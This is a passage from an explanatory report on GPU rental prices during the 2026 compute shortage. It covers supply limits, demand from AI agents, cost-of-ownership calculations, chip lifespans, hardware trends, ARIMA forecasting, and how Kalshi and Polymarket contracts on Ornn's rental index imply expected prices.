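| Early December | Ornn index | – | – | $8.92 |

Signs of a looser market appeared just as these prices reached their highs. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Soon afterwards, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some start-ups had rented more than they could use. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX, which rents out its AI data centres, had cut its Blackwell rate from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

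Both accounts could be right. After a 29% cut, SpaceX was still charging more than Ornn's B200 price, so the most expensive sellers may have been lowering their prices towards the index while the index was still rising. CFi.CN describes a small, one-off dip in on-demand prices and otherwise stable spot rents, based on data from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn. As of 4 December, the indexes had not confirmed a downturn, but they may be slow to show one if the first discounts go to large customers in private deals.

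### Chips, memory and power

Higher rental prices should attract more supply, but a cloud company needs servers, a building and electricity before it can rent out GPUs, and all three have been hard to get.

Memory became a serious constraint in January 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of server memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the parts' extra cost. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected enough profit from them. A memory shortage therefore raises the rent on GPUs that are already running, because it keeps competing machines off the market. SemiAnalysis also pointed to limited capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and to short supplies of the special memory that sits beside the processor.

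When cloud companies saw rents rising, they hurried to order hardware before its price rose further, which pushed up server prices again.

Electricity shortages take longer to fix. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) report in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that a grid connection can take more than five years in some US regions. A company that wants to generate its own power waits four to seven years for a new gas turbine, and transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years too.

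The rent a data center loses by opening late far exceeds what it would have spent on electricity. In the data Newkirk and colleagues use, a machine with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average, or about 0.9 kilowatts per GPU. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 9 cents per GPU-hour before cooling, compared with a rent of $2.35. At that rent, a site with 100,000 H100s that opens a year late forgoes about $2.1 billion. The study finds that a private solar and battery system is rarely the cheapest source of energy, but that one efficient design becomes the cheapest option modelled in 85% of US locations when the value of starting sooner is included. That share would drop to 55% if gas plants could be built faster.

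Because power is short, reports of unsold servers don't necessarily mean that rents will fall. A server adds nothing to the supply of GPU-hours until it is installed in a building with power, so chips can pile up in warehouses while rents stay high. CFi.CN mentions the worry that Nvidia may produce chips faster than data centres can install them.

### Agents, new laboratories and other sources of demand

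SemiAnalysis dates the turn in demand to December 2025, when AI agents "began to really work". An agent calls a model at each of the many steps in a task, and a user can run several agents at once, so one person can use far more computing time than by asking a chatbot questions. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code was among the most popular, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generators also added to demand, and newly funded laboratories spent much of what they raised on GPUs.

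These buyers did not cut back much as rental prices rose. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, which would let buyers absorb much higher prices. That estimate relies heavily on the firm's own experience as an enthusiastic user, and other companies may get less from the same tools.

Tunguz links the price jumps to new models, noting that every major release since September 2025 came just before or during a rise in B200 rents. The link is plausible, because new models attract users and some need more memory, but releases are so frequent that almost any price jump would fall near one. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* makes a similar claim about open models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips, citing a rise in H100 use and rents on Ornn's index after recent releases. Galaxy is an investor in Ornn.

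Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that by November businesses were using more AI while their spending on it had slowed sharply, because competition and cheap open models had cut the price of tokens. An economist at the payments company Ramp said the heaviest users were slowing their spending most. GPU demand depends on the amount of computing, so it can keep growing when spending doesn't. But the companies that rent GPUs must eventually cover the rent with money from customers or investors.

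Export policy has moved demand from one place to another. On 9 November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million. Such limits make chips scarcer for Chinese companies and, as Parekh points out, may free capacity for American ones in the short term.

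### Why newer chips did not sink the old ones

By March 2026, Blackwell capacity was as hard to find as Hopper capacity, so Hopper customers could not easily switch to the newer chips. A faster chip normally lowers the rent on its predecessor because customers switch unless the older chip becomes cheaper, and Blackwell was expected to have this effect on Hopper.

Older chips also remained useful. According to SemiAnalysis, the largest models run best on the newest systems, but H100s can still offer the best value for training. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest open model of a given ability completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and that running one on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips never sit idle. Real services have idle hours, which raise the cost, and Ornn has a commercial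 interest in older GPUs staying in demand. Still, it makes sense that cheap, capable models would give older chips profitable work.

The new generation may still have held down H100 rents. They seem to have hardly changed over six months, from a peak of $2.94 in May to $2.95 in November, while the B200 became much more expensive, though the two H100 figures come from different measures. The H200 cost 2.3 times as much as the H100 in the November figures, which would suggest that customers were paying mainly for its extra memory, but its premium in list prices was only 25% to 30%.

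### Long contracts and the short-term market

Most GPUs are never available for short-term rental because AI laboratories sign four- and five-year contracts for whole clusters. These clusters are often 50 or 100 megawatts, and SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Cloud companies like these deals because a bank will lend against five years of promised rent. In early 2026, the laboratories also renewed the contracts on their older H100 and H200 clusters, so chips that would normally have returned to the market stayed off it.

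GPU renters pay much higher rates for short contracts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre owners earn per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. The last column below converts those figures to an hourly price per GPU, using SemiAnalysis's estimate of 480 GPUs per megawatt.

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate price per GPU-hour |
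|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| 5 years (several deals) | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $2.30 to $4.40 |

The conversion is rough because the chips differ and companies count megawatts in different ways. Some of the five-year deals may also date from when rents were lower. Even so, the gap is large, at two to four times, and the short-term figure is close to the B200 prices that the indexes showed in November. A large laboratory may therefore pay far less than the quoted $9 an hour for a B200.

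### Price and availability

In March 2026, renters often couldn't get a GPU at the published price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper GPUs, a small cluster by industry standards, half the providers it asked were sold out.

In *ShuntServe*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) designed software to run large models on interruptible GPUs. For six days, from 13 to 18 March, they monitored which types they could get in one of Amazon's western US cloud regions. H100s were available 28.64% of the time, or about 41 of the 144 hours, and they never obtained a B200. Around that time, according to SemiAnalysis, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s, about six times the price on Ornn's index. Six days in one region during a severe shortage can't establish what is normal, but they show that a chip may have a price even when nobody can rent it.

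Low availability also reduces the savings from interruptible chips. Suppose an interruptible H100 costs 70% less than an on-demand one, and a service that must run all day uses it whenever it can. With interruptible chips available 28.64% of the time, the service pays full price the rest of the time and saves 20% overall (0.2864 × 70%). A training job that can stop and restart could get the full discount by running only on interruptible chips, but 100 hours of work would then take about 350 hours, more than two weeks. Jeong and colleagues dealt with the shortage by combining less powerful GPUs, which were often easier to find. Their system produced 31% to 32% more work per dollar than on-demand machines.

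On-demand prices are slow to reflect a shortage, so a budget based on posted rates can seem sufficient until the work is due to start.

### How a small change in demand moves the price

When supply can't grow for months, the price has to rise until enough customers give up or postpone their work. How far it rises depends on how readily they do so. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price goes up by 1%. If e stays constant and supply is fixed, then

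new price ÷ old price = (new demand ÷ old demand)^(1/e),

where "demand" means the number of GPUs customers would want at the old price.

In a hypothetical market of 100,000 GPUs, long contracts tie up 90,000, and the other 10,000 are all in use in the short-term market. If new customers want 3,000 more, or 3% of all GPUs, short-term demand rises by 30%. With an elasticity e of 0.5, the short-term price rises by 69% (1.3² = 1.69). If all 100,000 GPUs had been open to short-term bidding at the same elasticity, the price would have risen by only 6% (1.03² ≈ 1.06).

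The result is sensitive to e, which nobody has measured well for GPU rental. With an e of 2, meaning customers cut back readily, the same 3,000 extra GPUs raise the price by only 14%. Subletting also reduces the increase, because some contract holders will rent out chips they can spare if the price is high enough. SemiAnalysis heard of renters doing this early in 2026.

The same arithmetic applies when capacity returns to the market. If a laboratory releases 3,000 GPUs into the original short-term market of 10,000, the price falls by 41% at an e of 0.5, even though the total number of GPUs hasn't changed. Large customers can sometimes release capacity quickly. For example, after an initial period, SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can be ended with 90 days' notice.

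## Forecasts from costs, hardware trends and past prices

Forecasters can predict next year's GPU rental prices from the cost of owning a GPU, the pace at which chips improve, or recent prices. All three are easier to observe than supply and demand, which forecasters can't use to work out prices when nobody outside a large laboratory knows how many GPUs it is about to release.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Horizon |
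|---|---|---|---|
| Cost build-up | Purchase cost, cost of capital, useful life, share of hours rented, running cost | The rent at which owners cover their costs | Two years or more |
| Hardware trend | Today's price and the yearly gain in computation per dollar | The future price of a fixed amount of computation | Several years |
| Time series | Frequent records of past prices | The price over the next few periods | Hours to weeks |

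None of the three methods works well for forecasts between a few weeks and about two years ahead, where most rental decisions fall. Prediction markets and planned futures cover part of that range.

### The cost of supplying a GPU-hour

A company that buys GPUs to rent them out has to recover the purchase price, pay a return to whoever put up the money, and cover the cost of running the machines. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a spreadsheet sold to cloud companies and their lenders, adds up servers, networking, data-centre space, power and the cost of capital. A simple version fits in one line:

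hourly cost = (purchase cost × annuity factor) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours rented) + running cost per rented hour.

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The annuity factor is the yearly payment, per dollar borrowed, that pays off a loan with interest over the life of the GPU. At an interest rate r and a life of n years, it is

annuity factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

The purchase cost must include the chip's share of the server, network and storage. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the cost of an H100 bought in late 2023 at $40,000 with these included, while Epoch AI estimates that the chip alone cost about $30,000 that year. Zeoli uses $0.40 an hour for running costs, nearly all of it for colocation (space and cooling in a data centre).

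Suppose the owner pays 10% a year for capital and rents the GPU out for 80% of all hours. Over a five-year life the annuity factor is 0.264, so the GPU must bring in $10,552 a year above its running cost. That is $1.51 for each of the 7,008 rented hours, and adding the running cost of $0.40 an hour brings the total to $1.91. With a three-year life, the total is $2.70. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the running cost fixed.

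| Case | Cost per rented hour |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, as above | $1.91 |
| Three-year life | $2.70 |
| Eight-year life | $1.47 |
| 60% of hours rented | $2.41 |
| 5% cost of capital | $1.72 |
| $50,000 per installed GPU | $2.28 |

Some published versions leave out the cost of capital. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), for example, divides the purchase price by the hours in the GPU's life and adds electricity and 3% a year for maintenance. Without the cost of capital, the five-year figure above drops to $1.54, and an owner who charged that much would recover the $40,000 but earn no return on it.

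The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that the rent stays level for the chip's whole life. If rents fall 18% a year, the owner needs $2.63 in the first year to earn the same 10%, and the rent falls to $1.19 by the fifth. Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an older cost model, assumed that rents would halve over five years and gave a similar starting rent of $2.85 for a return of just over 10%. It estimated that owners would lose money below $1.65. The price of one-year H100 contracts bottomed out just above that threshold, at $1.70 in October 2025.

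### Why rents stray from cost

When rents are well above $1.91, companies have a reason to build more capacity, and when rents are well below it they stop ordering. Either response takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so full cost is little help in forecasting the rent six months from now.

In a glut, rents can fall far below full cost, because the owner has already paid for the chip and any rent above the running cost is better than none. The lower limit may be under $0.40, because an owner who has signed a colocation lease saves only the electricity by switching the chip off, about 9 cents an hour for an H100. The owner may also be unable to sell the chip. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, reports that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale, effectively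 forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, so they have to keep renting the chips out even in a falling market.

Cape Fear Advisors point out that, in normal times, a large customer won't pay more for a GPU-hour than it would cost to produce one itself. But producing its own doesn't help a customer that needs GPUs next month and would have to wait two years for a building. In late November 2026, the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, about 54% above the five-year cost.

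### How long a GPU stays worth renting

Shortening the assumed life from five years to three adds 79 cents to the hourly cost, more than any other change in the table, and people in the industry disagree about which is right. The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips have an economic life of two to three years. Large technology companies spread the cost over a longer period, which makes their yearly expenses smaller. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) recounts Burry's estimate that the largest of them will understate this expense by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review.

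GPUs rarely wear out in three years. Zeoli cites records from Delta, an academic computing cluster, whose operators replaced about 0.4% of their A100s and 0.8% of their H100s a year. The often-quoted 9% failure rate comes from a Meta training run and counts interruptions, most of which a restart can fix. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more. Jean Zay is a public facility, though, so it doesn't have to earn a market rent on its GPUs.

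The better argument for a long life is that an owner keeps a chip running as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, and for old chips it still does. Zeoli puts the rent of the A100, launched in 2020, at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, roughly three times its running cost. Amazon charged $4.10 at launch, which gives the 18% yearly decline used above. The true decline is probably slower, since $4.10 was a hyperscaler's list price and the recent figures look like those of cheaper sellers. Even at 18% a year, the A100's rent would take another five to seven years to fall to $0.40. In August 2026 CoreWeave announced a new contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* treats the deal as proof that the chips can make money for nine years. The deal is good evidence of demand, but the hourly rate would be more useful to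 a forecaster than the end date.

The case for a short chip life is strongest where electricity is scarce. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argues that an owner with a fixed power supply should compare an old chip with the newer chip that could use the same power. Replacing the old chip can then be worthwhile even while it rents for well above its running cost.

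A rough calculation shows when an owner gains by replacing H100s with newer GB300s. A megawatt supports about 760 H100s, by Newkirk and colleagues' figures, or 480 GB300s, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The calculation assumes that a GB300 costs $60,000 installed and $0.64 an hour to run, for a full cost of $2.90 an hour over five years. If it rents for $8.92 an hour, the early December price of a B200 on Ornn's index, the owner gains by replacing any H100 that rents for less than $4.20. If it rents for $4.40, at the top of the range for five-year contracts, the H100 must rent for less than $1.35 to be worth replacing. The H100's actual price of $2.95 is between these two thresholds, so the argument for early replacement depends on short-term Blackwell rents staying high for years. Few owners would bet on that without a contract, and the old building may not be able to power or cool the new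 machines.

Princeton CITP also warned that Nvidia's yearly releases would flood the market with used chips, and judged that December 2025 rents, $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, were barely above running costs. By Zeoli's estimate, those rents were well above running costs, and they then rose. A glut could still come, though. MBI Deep Dives points out in *The Shape of Compute Curve* that old GPUs would have rented for much less in 2026 without coding agents such as Claude Code, and asks whether anyone can count on another such source of demand in two years.

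Resale prices look worse for owners than rents do. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running large models on discarded hardware, found that by March 2026 a used 40-gigabyte A100 sold for $1,900, or 84% below its original price. The V100, the generation before it, sold for $60. Yet an A100 that rents for $1.02 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run earns over $4,000 a year at 80% use, more than twice its resale price. Part of the gap may come from comparing different versions of the card. The rest suggests that much of a rented card's value comes from the power, cooling and networking around it, which the buyer of a used card doesn't get.

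Epoch AI found that leading chips from the V100 onward were last used to train a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after release. They are then used for smaller models and inference, so this figure is not a GPU's full lifespan, although it is sometimes treated as one.

On the evidence to December 2026, six years of rentable life looks more realistic than three, but a longer life doesn't guarantee the buyer a good return. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 and rented at short-term prices 70% of the time earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, the same chip would earn about $8,000 a year and take five years to pay for itself, before any interest. A realistic path for rents therefore matters as much to a cost forecast as the chip's rentable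 life.

### Turning hardware progress into a price

Once newer chips are plentiful, they should pull down the H100's rent. A hardware trend is an attempt to say how fast.

Epoch AI measures the trend from the chips that companies bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025:

performance per dollar = combined performance of the chips sold ÷ total spending on them.

Performance per dollar rises by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, according to an exponential curve fitted to data on 24 chips. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, and the rate before adjusting for inflation is 45%. The fit gives more weight to chips that sold more. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip does not score higher just for using shorter, less precise numbers. The longer-run trend is slower, with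 performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or rising 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips.

To turn a growth rate g into a price t years from now, the forecaster divides:

future price = today's price ÷ (1 + g)^t.

A 49% gain in computation per dollar cuts the price of a given computation by 33%, since 1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67. The table starts from the H100's price of $2.95 in November 2026 and shows what the same amount of computation would cost later, in constant dollars.

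| Yearly gain in computation per dollar | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | $2.78 | $2.63 | $2.48 |
| 32% (since the early 2010s) | $2.23 | $1.69 | $1.28 |
| 49% (fit for 2023 to 2025) | $1.98 | $1.33 | $0.89 |
| 100% (mid-2024 to 2025) | $1.48 | $0.74 | $0.37 |

The table includes the first and last rows because progress comes in bursts. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rough doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A curve fitted to either period alone would have been badly wrong about the other. The $0.37 in the bottom corner is less than the $0.40 it costs to run an H100, so at that price only an owner who has to pay for colocation anyway would have reason to keep the chip running.

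None of these figures is a direct forecast of H100 rental prices. Epoch AI uses purchase prices, and rental prices can move in the opposite direction for a long time. At 49% a year, the one-year contract price would have fallen from $1.70 in October 2025 to about $1.44 by March 2026, but it rose to $2.35.

The trend is more useful for estimating where rents could settle once the shortage ends. At late-2025 prices, a GB300 offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Of the H100's five-year cost of $1.91, $1.51 is capital. If the other equipment costs scale with the price of the chip, the same computation on a GB300 needs $0.65 of capital and costs at most about $1.05 including running costs. So if Blackwell chips became plentiful at those prices, a customer who could use either chip would have no reason to pay much more than $1.05 for an H100, about a third of the November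 price. This calculation assumes peak performance, and many jobs get much less than the full advantage of a new chip.

### Why cheaper computation hasn't meant smaller bills

The amount of computation that goes into a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar.

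According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the computation used for frontier language models is growing 5-fold a year, the cost of training them 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The last two multiply to 5.2, close to the measured 5, although the estimates cover different years. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better hardware for one-quarter.

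With a fixed budget, a laboratory could train with 49% more computation each year. Frontier laboratories want five times as much each year, so their spending rises even though each operation gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, total compute spending is growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. This growth in demand is one reason rents could rise in 2026 while chips kept improving, and a forecast that extends only the hardware trend leaves it out.

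An older breakdown by Epoch AI is closer to what the rental market sells, which is GPU-hours. It splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips per run (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). The last two imply that the GPU-hours in a frontier training run grew about 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and that frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. If laboratories then wanted GPU-hours to keep growing at the same pace, they would have to increase the chips per run 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, which would add to the demand for large clusters.

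### Forecasting from past prices

Over a few hours, neither construction costs nor chip design changes, and the best guide to the next price is usually the last few. The standard statistical tool is ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Integrated" means that the model forecasts changes in the price and adds them up to get the level. "Autoregressive" means that each change depends partly on earlier changes. "Moving average" has an unusual meaning here, which is that the forecast also takes account of the model's own recent errors. With one term of each kind, the model is

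next change = φ × last change + θ × last forecast error,

where the forecaster picks the values of φ and θ that best fit past data.

Suppose that φ is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. The price has just risen from $1.00 to $1.06, and the model had predicted $1.04, a forecast error of 2 cents. The next change is 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4 cents, so the forecast is $1.094. For the period after that, the forecast error isn't known yet and counts as zero, so the change is 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.7 cents and the forecast is $1.111. Each later change is half the size of the one before, and the forecast levels off just below $1.13. Simple ARIMA forecasts typically flatten like this, with almost no further change after a few periods. If φ and θ are both zero, the model is exactly a no-change forecast.

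If half-hourly price changes are independent and typically about 1%, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the number of half-hours, reaching about 7% after a day and 38% after a month.

### An application to scheduling

In *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (December 2025), Kong, Xu and colleagues used ARIMA forecasts to decide when to rent interruptible GPUs. They recorded the price and availability of A100s on Vast.ai every half hour for ten days. The median price was about 60% of the 90th-percentile price, so choosing when to rent could save money. More GPUs were available during the day than at night, which made availability partly predictable. Their charts show the forecasts following both price and availability closely, but the paper doesn't compare the forecasts with a no-change forecast, which can also look good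 half an hour ahead.

The job is fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model with a little extra training. It has a deadline, and the customer can use cheap interruptible GPUs, dependable on-demand ones or a mixture. Kong and colleagues give the example of a job of 20 units of work due in five periods, where an on-demand GPU costs 1 per period.

| Strategy | Work finished | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand GPUs only | 20 | 20 |
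| Interruptible GPUs whenever available | 16 (misses the deadline) | 11.8 |
| Keep to a steady schedule, no forecast | 20 | 12.4 |
| Perfect forecast | 20 | 11.8 |
| Wrong forecast (always six interruptible GPUs) | 20 | 15 |

In this example, a perfect forecast saves 5% compared with a steady schedule, and the wrong forecast costs 21% more. Most of the saving comes from using interruptible GPUs at all.

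Their full method forecasts up to two and a half hours ahead and updates the forecast every half hour. When the job is ahead of schedule, it rents only interruptible GPUs below a chosen price. When the job is behind, it calculates the most profitable mix of GPUs over the forecast period. It then averages the last few plans to reduce the effect of any one bad forecast. A second method uses no forecasts. A separate program tracks how 112 versions of the two methods would have done on each job and shifts towards the most successful, which protects the customer when forecasts get worse.

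Kong and colleagues tested this in simulations of a job that needs about five hours on eight A100s. The forecasting method did 49.0% better than using only on-demand GPUs, 54.8% better than taking every interruptible GPU first and 33.4% better than a steady schedule. These percentages are gains in the value of the finished job minus its cost, not cost savings. If a job is worth $100 and costs $60 on demand, a 49% improvement raises the profit from $40 to about $60 and cuts the cost by about a third. The gain over their own method without forecasts was 23.2%, which is the closest measure of what the forecasts contributed, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

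A customer with flexible jobs could probably get some of this benefit in practice, but the simulations scaled down worldwide availability to imitate a single region, and real regions may be harder to predict. The same model would be of little use for forecasting prices several months ahead, because ten days of data from one marketplace can't show how rental prices respond to a memory shortage or a new generation of chips.

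## How prediction markets price future GPU rents

Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, let traders bet on GPU rents from about a week to a year ahead, the range where cost models and past prices are least useful for forecasting. Both pay out according to Ornn's index of completed rentals (Denk and Shehdula, *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*, Allium, 2026).

### A contract at 30 cents

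On 6 August 2026, a Kalshi contract cost 30 cents and would pay $1 if the H200 rented for more than $5 an hour on average over August, and nothing otherwise (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). Such contracts are called event contracts.

A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to get back 40 cents on average, so buying at 30 cents looks profitable. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% buys the "no" contract instead. It costs about 70 cents and pays $1 if the average is $5 or less, so it is worth 80 cents to that trader. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance, which is why people read a price of 30 cents as a chance of roughly 30%.

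Because of fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, a prediction market gives a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose the best offer to buy is 25 cents, the best offer to sell is 35 cents and the exchange charges 1 cent per contract. Buying then makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 36%, and selling only for someone who puts it below 24%. The prices therefore imply only that the chance is between 24% and 36%, even if the last trade was at 30 cents.

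Traders also pay in full when they buy, so they give up the interest they could earn elsewhere until the result is known. Over a few weeks this hardly matters, since 25 days' interest on 30 cents at 4% a year is less than a tenth of a cent. It matters more for unlikely events a year away. If an event has a 2% chance but a "yes" contract costs 5 cents, a trader can profit by paying 95 cents for a "no" contract worth 98 cents on average. That is a return of 3.2% over the year, so a trader who can earn 4% elsewhere has no reason to make the trade. Prices for unlikely events far in the future can therefore stay too high, unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds.

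The price may also include a risk premium, because a company that fears high rents might knowingly pay more than fair odds for protection.

### Date, average and touch contracts

Two contracts with the same chip, month and threshold can have very different chances of paying out. GPU contracts come in three designs.

| Design | Pays if the index | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | is above the threshold on one named day | Polymarket: B200 at $8.00 or more on 30 June |
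| Average | averages more than the threshold over a month | Kalshi: H200 above $5 in August |
| Touch | reaches the threshold on any day in the period | Polymarket: B200 at $5.75 or more by 31 May |

A touch contract is at least as likely to pay as a date contract with the same threshold and end date, because an index that finishes above the threshold has also reached it. The touch contract also pays if the index rises above the threshold and then falls back.

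In an invented example, an index starts at $5.00 and moves at random each day with no trend, and its typical change over 30 days (one standard deviation) is 50 cents. For a threshold of $5.50, the chances are about:

- 27% that the index reaches $5.50 on at least one day,
- 16% that it is above $5.50 on day 30,
- 5% that it averages more than $5.50 over the 30 days.

Once the index has reached $5.50, it is about as likely to finish below that level as above it. The chance of reaching $5.50 at any point would therefore be double the chance of finishing above it, or 32%. It is a little lower here because the index is published only once a day and usually jumps past $5.50 rather than landing on it.

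The average has the lowest chance because the other weeks dilute a single expensive one. The average also becomes easier to predict as the month goes on. If the H200 had averaged $4.90 over the first 20 days of August, the other 11 days would have needed to average more than $5.18 for the Kalshi contract to pay.

Touch and date contracts can settle differently on the same prices, as the B200 shows. According to 许's *另类数据拉响警报*, a Chinese market report from late June, Ornn's index for the chip peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and fell to $4.22 by 21 June. A $6 touch contract covering those weeks would have paid, but a $6 date contract for 21 June would not. By 20 July the index had climbed to about $7.09, so real GPU rents can move much more in a month than in the invented example.

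A contract's title doesn't always reveal its design. Solflare's *Price of NVIDIA H200 compute by Jun 30, 2026?* (2026) shows a Kalshi contract that pays if the H200's value is above $3.19 "by" 30 June, which could mean on 30 June or at any time before it.

The rules also cover late or missing data. For the same contract, Kalshi ignores any revision Ornn makes after the expiry date, and if Ornn has no data by then, every threshold pays nothing. The price is therefore the chance that the rent is above $3.19 and that Ornn publishes it by then. According to Struct, a site that lists these markets, a daily value in Polymarket's date contract becomes final once Ornn publishes the next day's value. If that hasn't happened after seven days, a fallback rule applies.

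### From a ladder to an expected price

A single contract gives the chance of exceeding one price, but a budget needs an expected price. A strike ladder, which is a set of contracts on the same price and date with different thresholds, provides enough information to estimate it. The method rests on an identity that holds for any quantity that can't be negative:

expected price = area under the curve of P(price > x), for x from zero upwards,

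where P(price > x) is the chance that the price ends above x.

To see why, imagine a separate contract for every whole cent from zero up, each paying 1 cent if the rent ends above its level. If the rent ends at $5.50, the 550 contracts from zero to $5.49 pay a total of $5.50. The full set always pays the final rent, so its fair price is the expected rent. Each contract is worth 1 cent times the chance that the rent ends above its level, and these values add up to the area under the curve.

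Real ladders have far fewer thresholds, or rungs. Suppose there are four, at $4, $5, $6 and $7, with contracts priced at 95, 70, 30 and 5 cents. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to draw straight lines between these points.

| Part of the price | Average chance of exceeding it | Adds to the expected price |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $4 | treated as 100% | $4.000 |
| $4 to $5 | (95% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 82.5% | $0.825 |
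| $5 to $6 | (70% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 50% | $0.500 |
| $6 to $7 | (30% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 17.5% | $0.175 |
| Total | | $5.50 |

This leaves out the two tails. The rent has a 5% chance of ending below $4, which lowers the expected price, and a 5% chance of ending above $7, which raises it. If the rent ends an average of 50 cents outside the ladder in each case, the two corrections are 2.5 cents each and cancel out.

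The two tails needn't cancel, because rents can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose the rent would exceed $7 mainly in a severe shortage, and would then average $10. The upper tail would add 15 cents to the expected price instead of 2.5, raising it to about $5.63. If the true chance of exceeding $7 is only 2%, the upper tail would add 6 cents. A forecaster has to guess how far above $7 the rent would go, and the top rung's price is a poor estimate of the chance of exceeding $7 because locked-up money distorts long-shot prices most.

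The straight lines are also an assumption. The ladder shows only that the chance of exceeding any price between $5 and $6 is between 30% and 70%. Even ignoring the tails, these four prices are consistent with any expected rent from $5.05 to $5.95. Placing the rungs closer together narrows this range.

### Rungs that don't trade or that contradict each other

If the $5 rung never trades, a straight line from $4 to $6 gives an expected price of $5.43 instead of $5.50. A stale price is harder to notice than a missing one. If a rung last traded two weeks ago, the rent may have changed by 10% since then, so current offers to buy and sell are a better guide than the last trade. Armani's chart of Kalshi prices for Dune counts only rungs that had traded, and dotted lines span the weeks when those rungs gave no usable reading.

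A ladder is also less useful when its price thresholds are all far from the likely rent. In the H200 listing that Solflare shows, the contracts at $2.39, $2.99 and $3.19 all stood at 99%. Those odds indicate that the rent would almost certainly be above $3.19, but not whether to expect $3.50 or $5.

The prices of two rungs are inconsistent when the higher threshold costs more than the lower one. Suppose "above $5" costs 35 cents and "above $6" costs 40 cents. The rent can't exceed $6 without exceeding $5, so at least one of these prices is wrong. A trader can buy "yes" on $5 for 35 cents and "no" on $6 for 60 cents, spending 95 cents. The pair pays $2 if the rent ends above $5 but no higher than $6, and $1 otherwise. The trader makes at least 5 cents either way, so trading should soon remove the inconsistency.

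The contradiction can last in a thin market because fees reduce the 5-cent profit and only a few contracts may be on offer at those prices. A forecaster can correct the curve by assigning both rungs their average price, 37.5%, or by giving more weight to the one that trades more. Contradictions of several cents also suggest that the ladder is too thin to support a rent forecast to the nearest 10 cents.

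### A full ladder from December 2026

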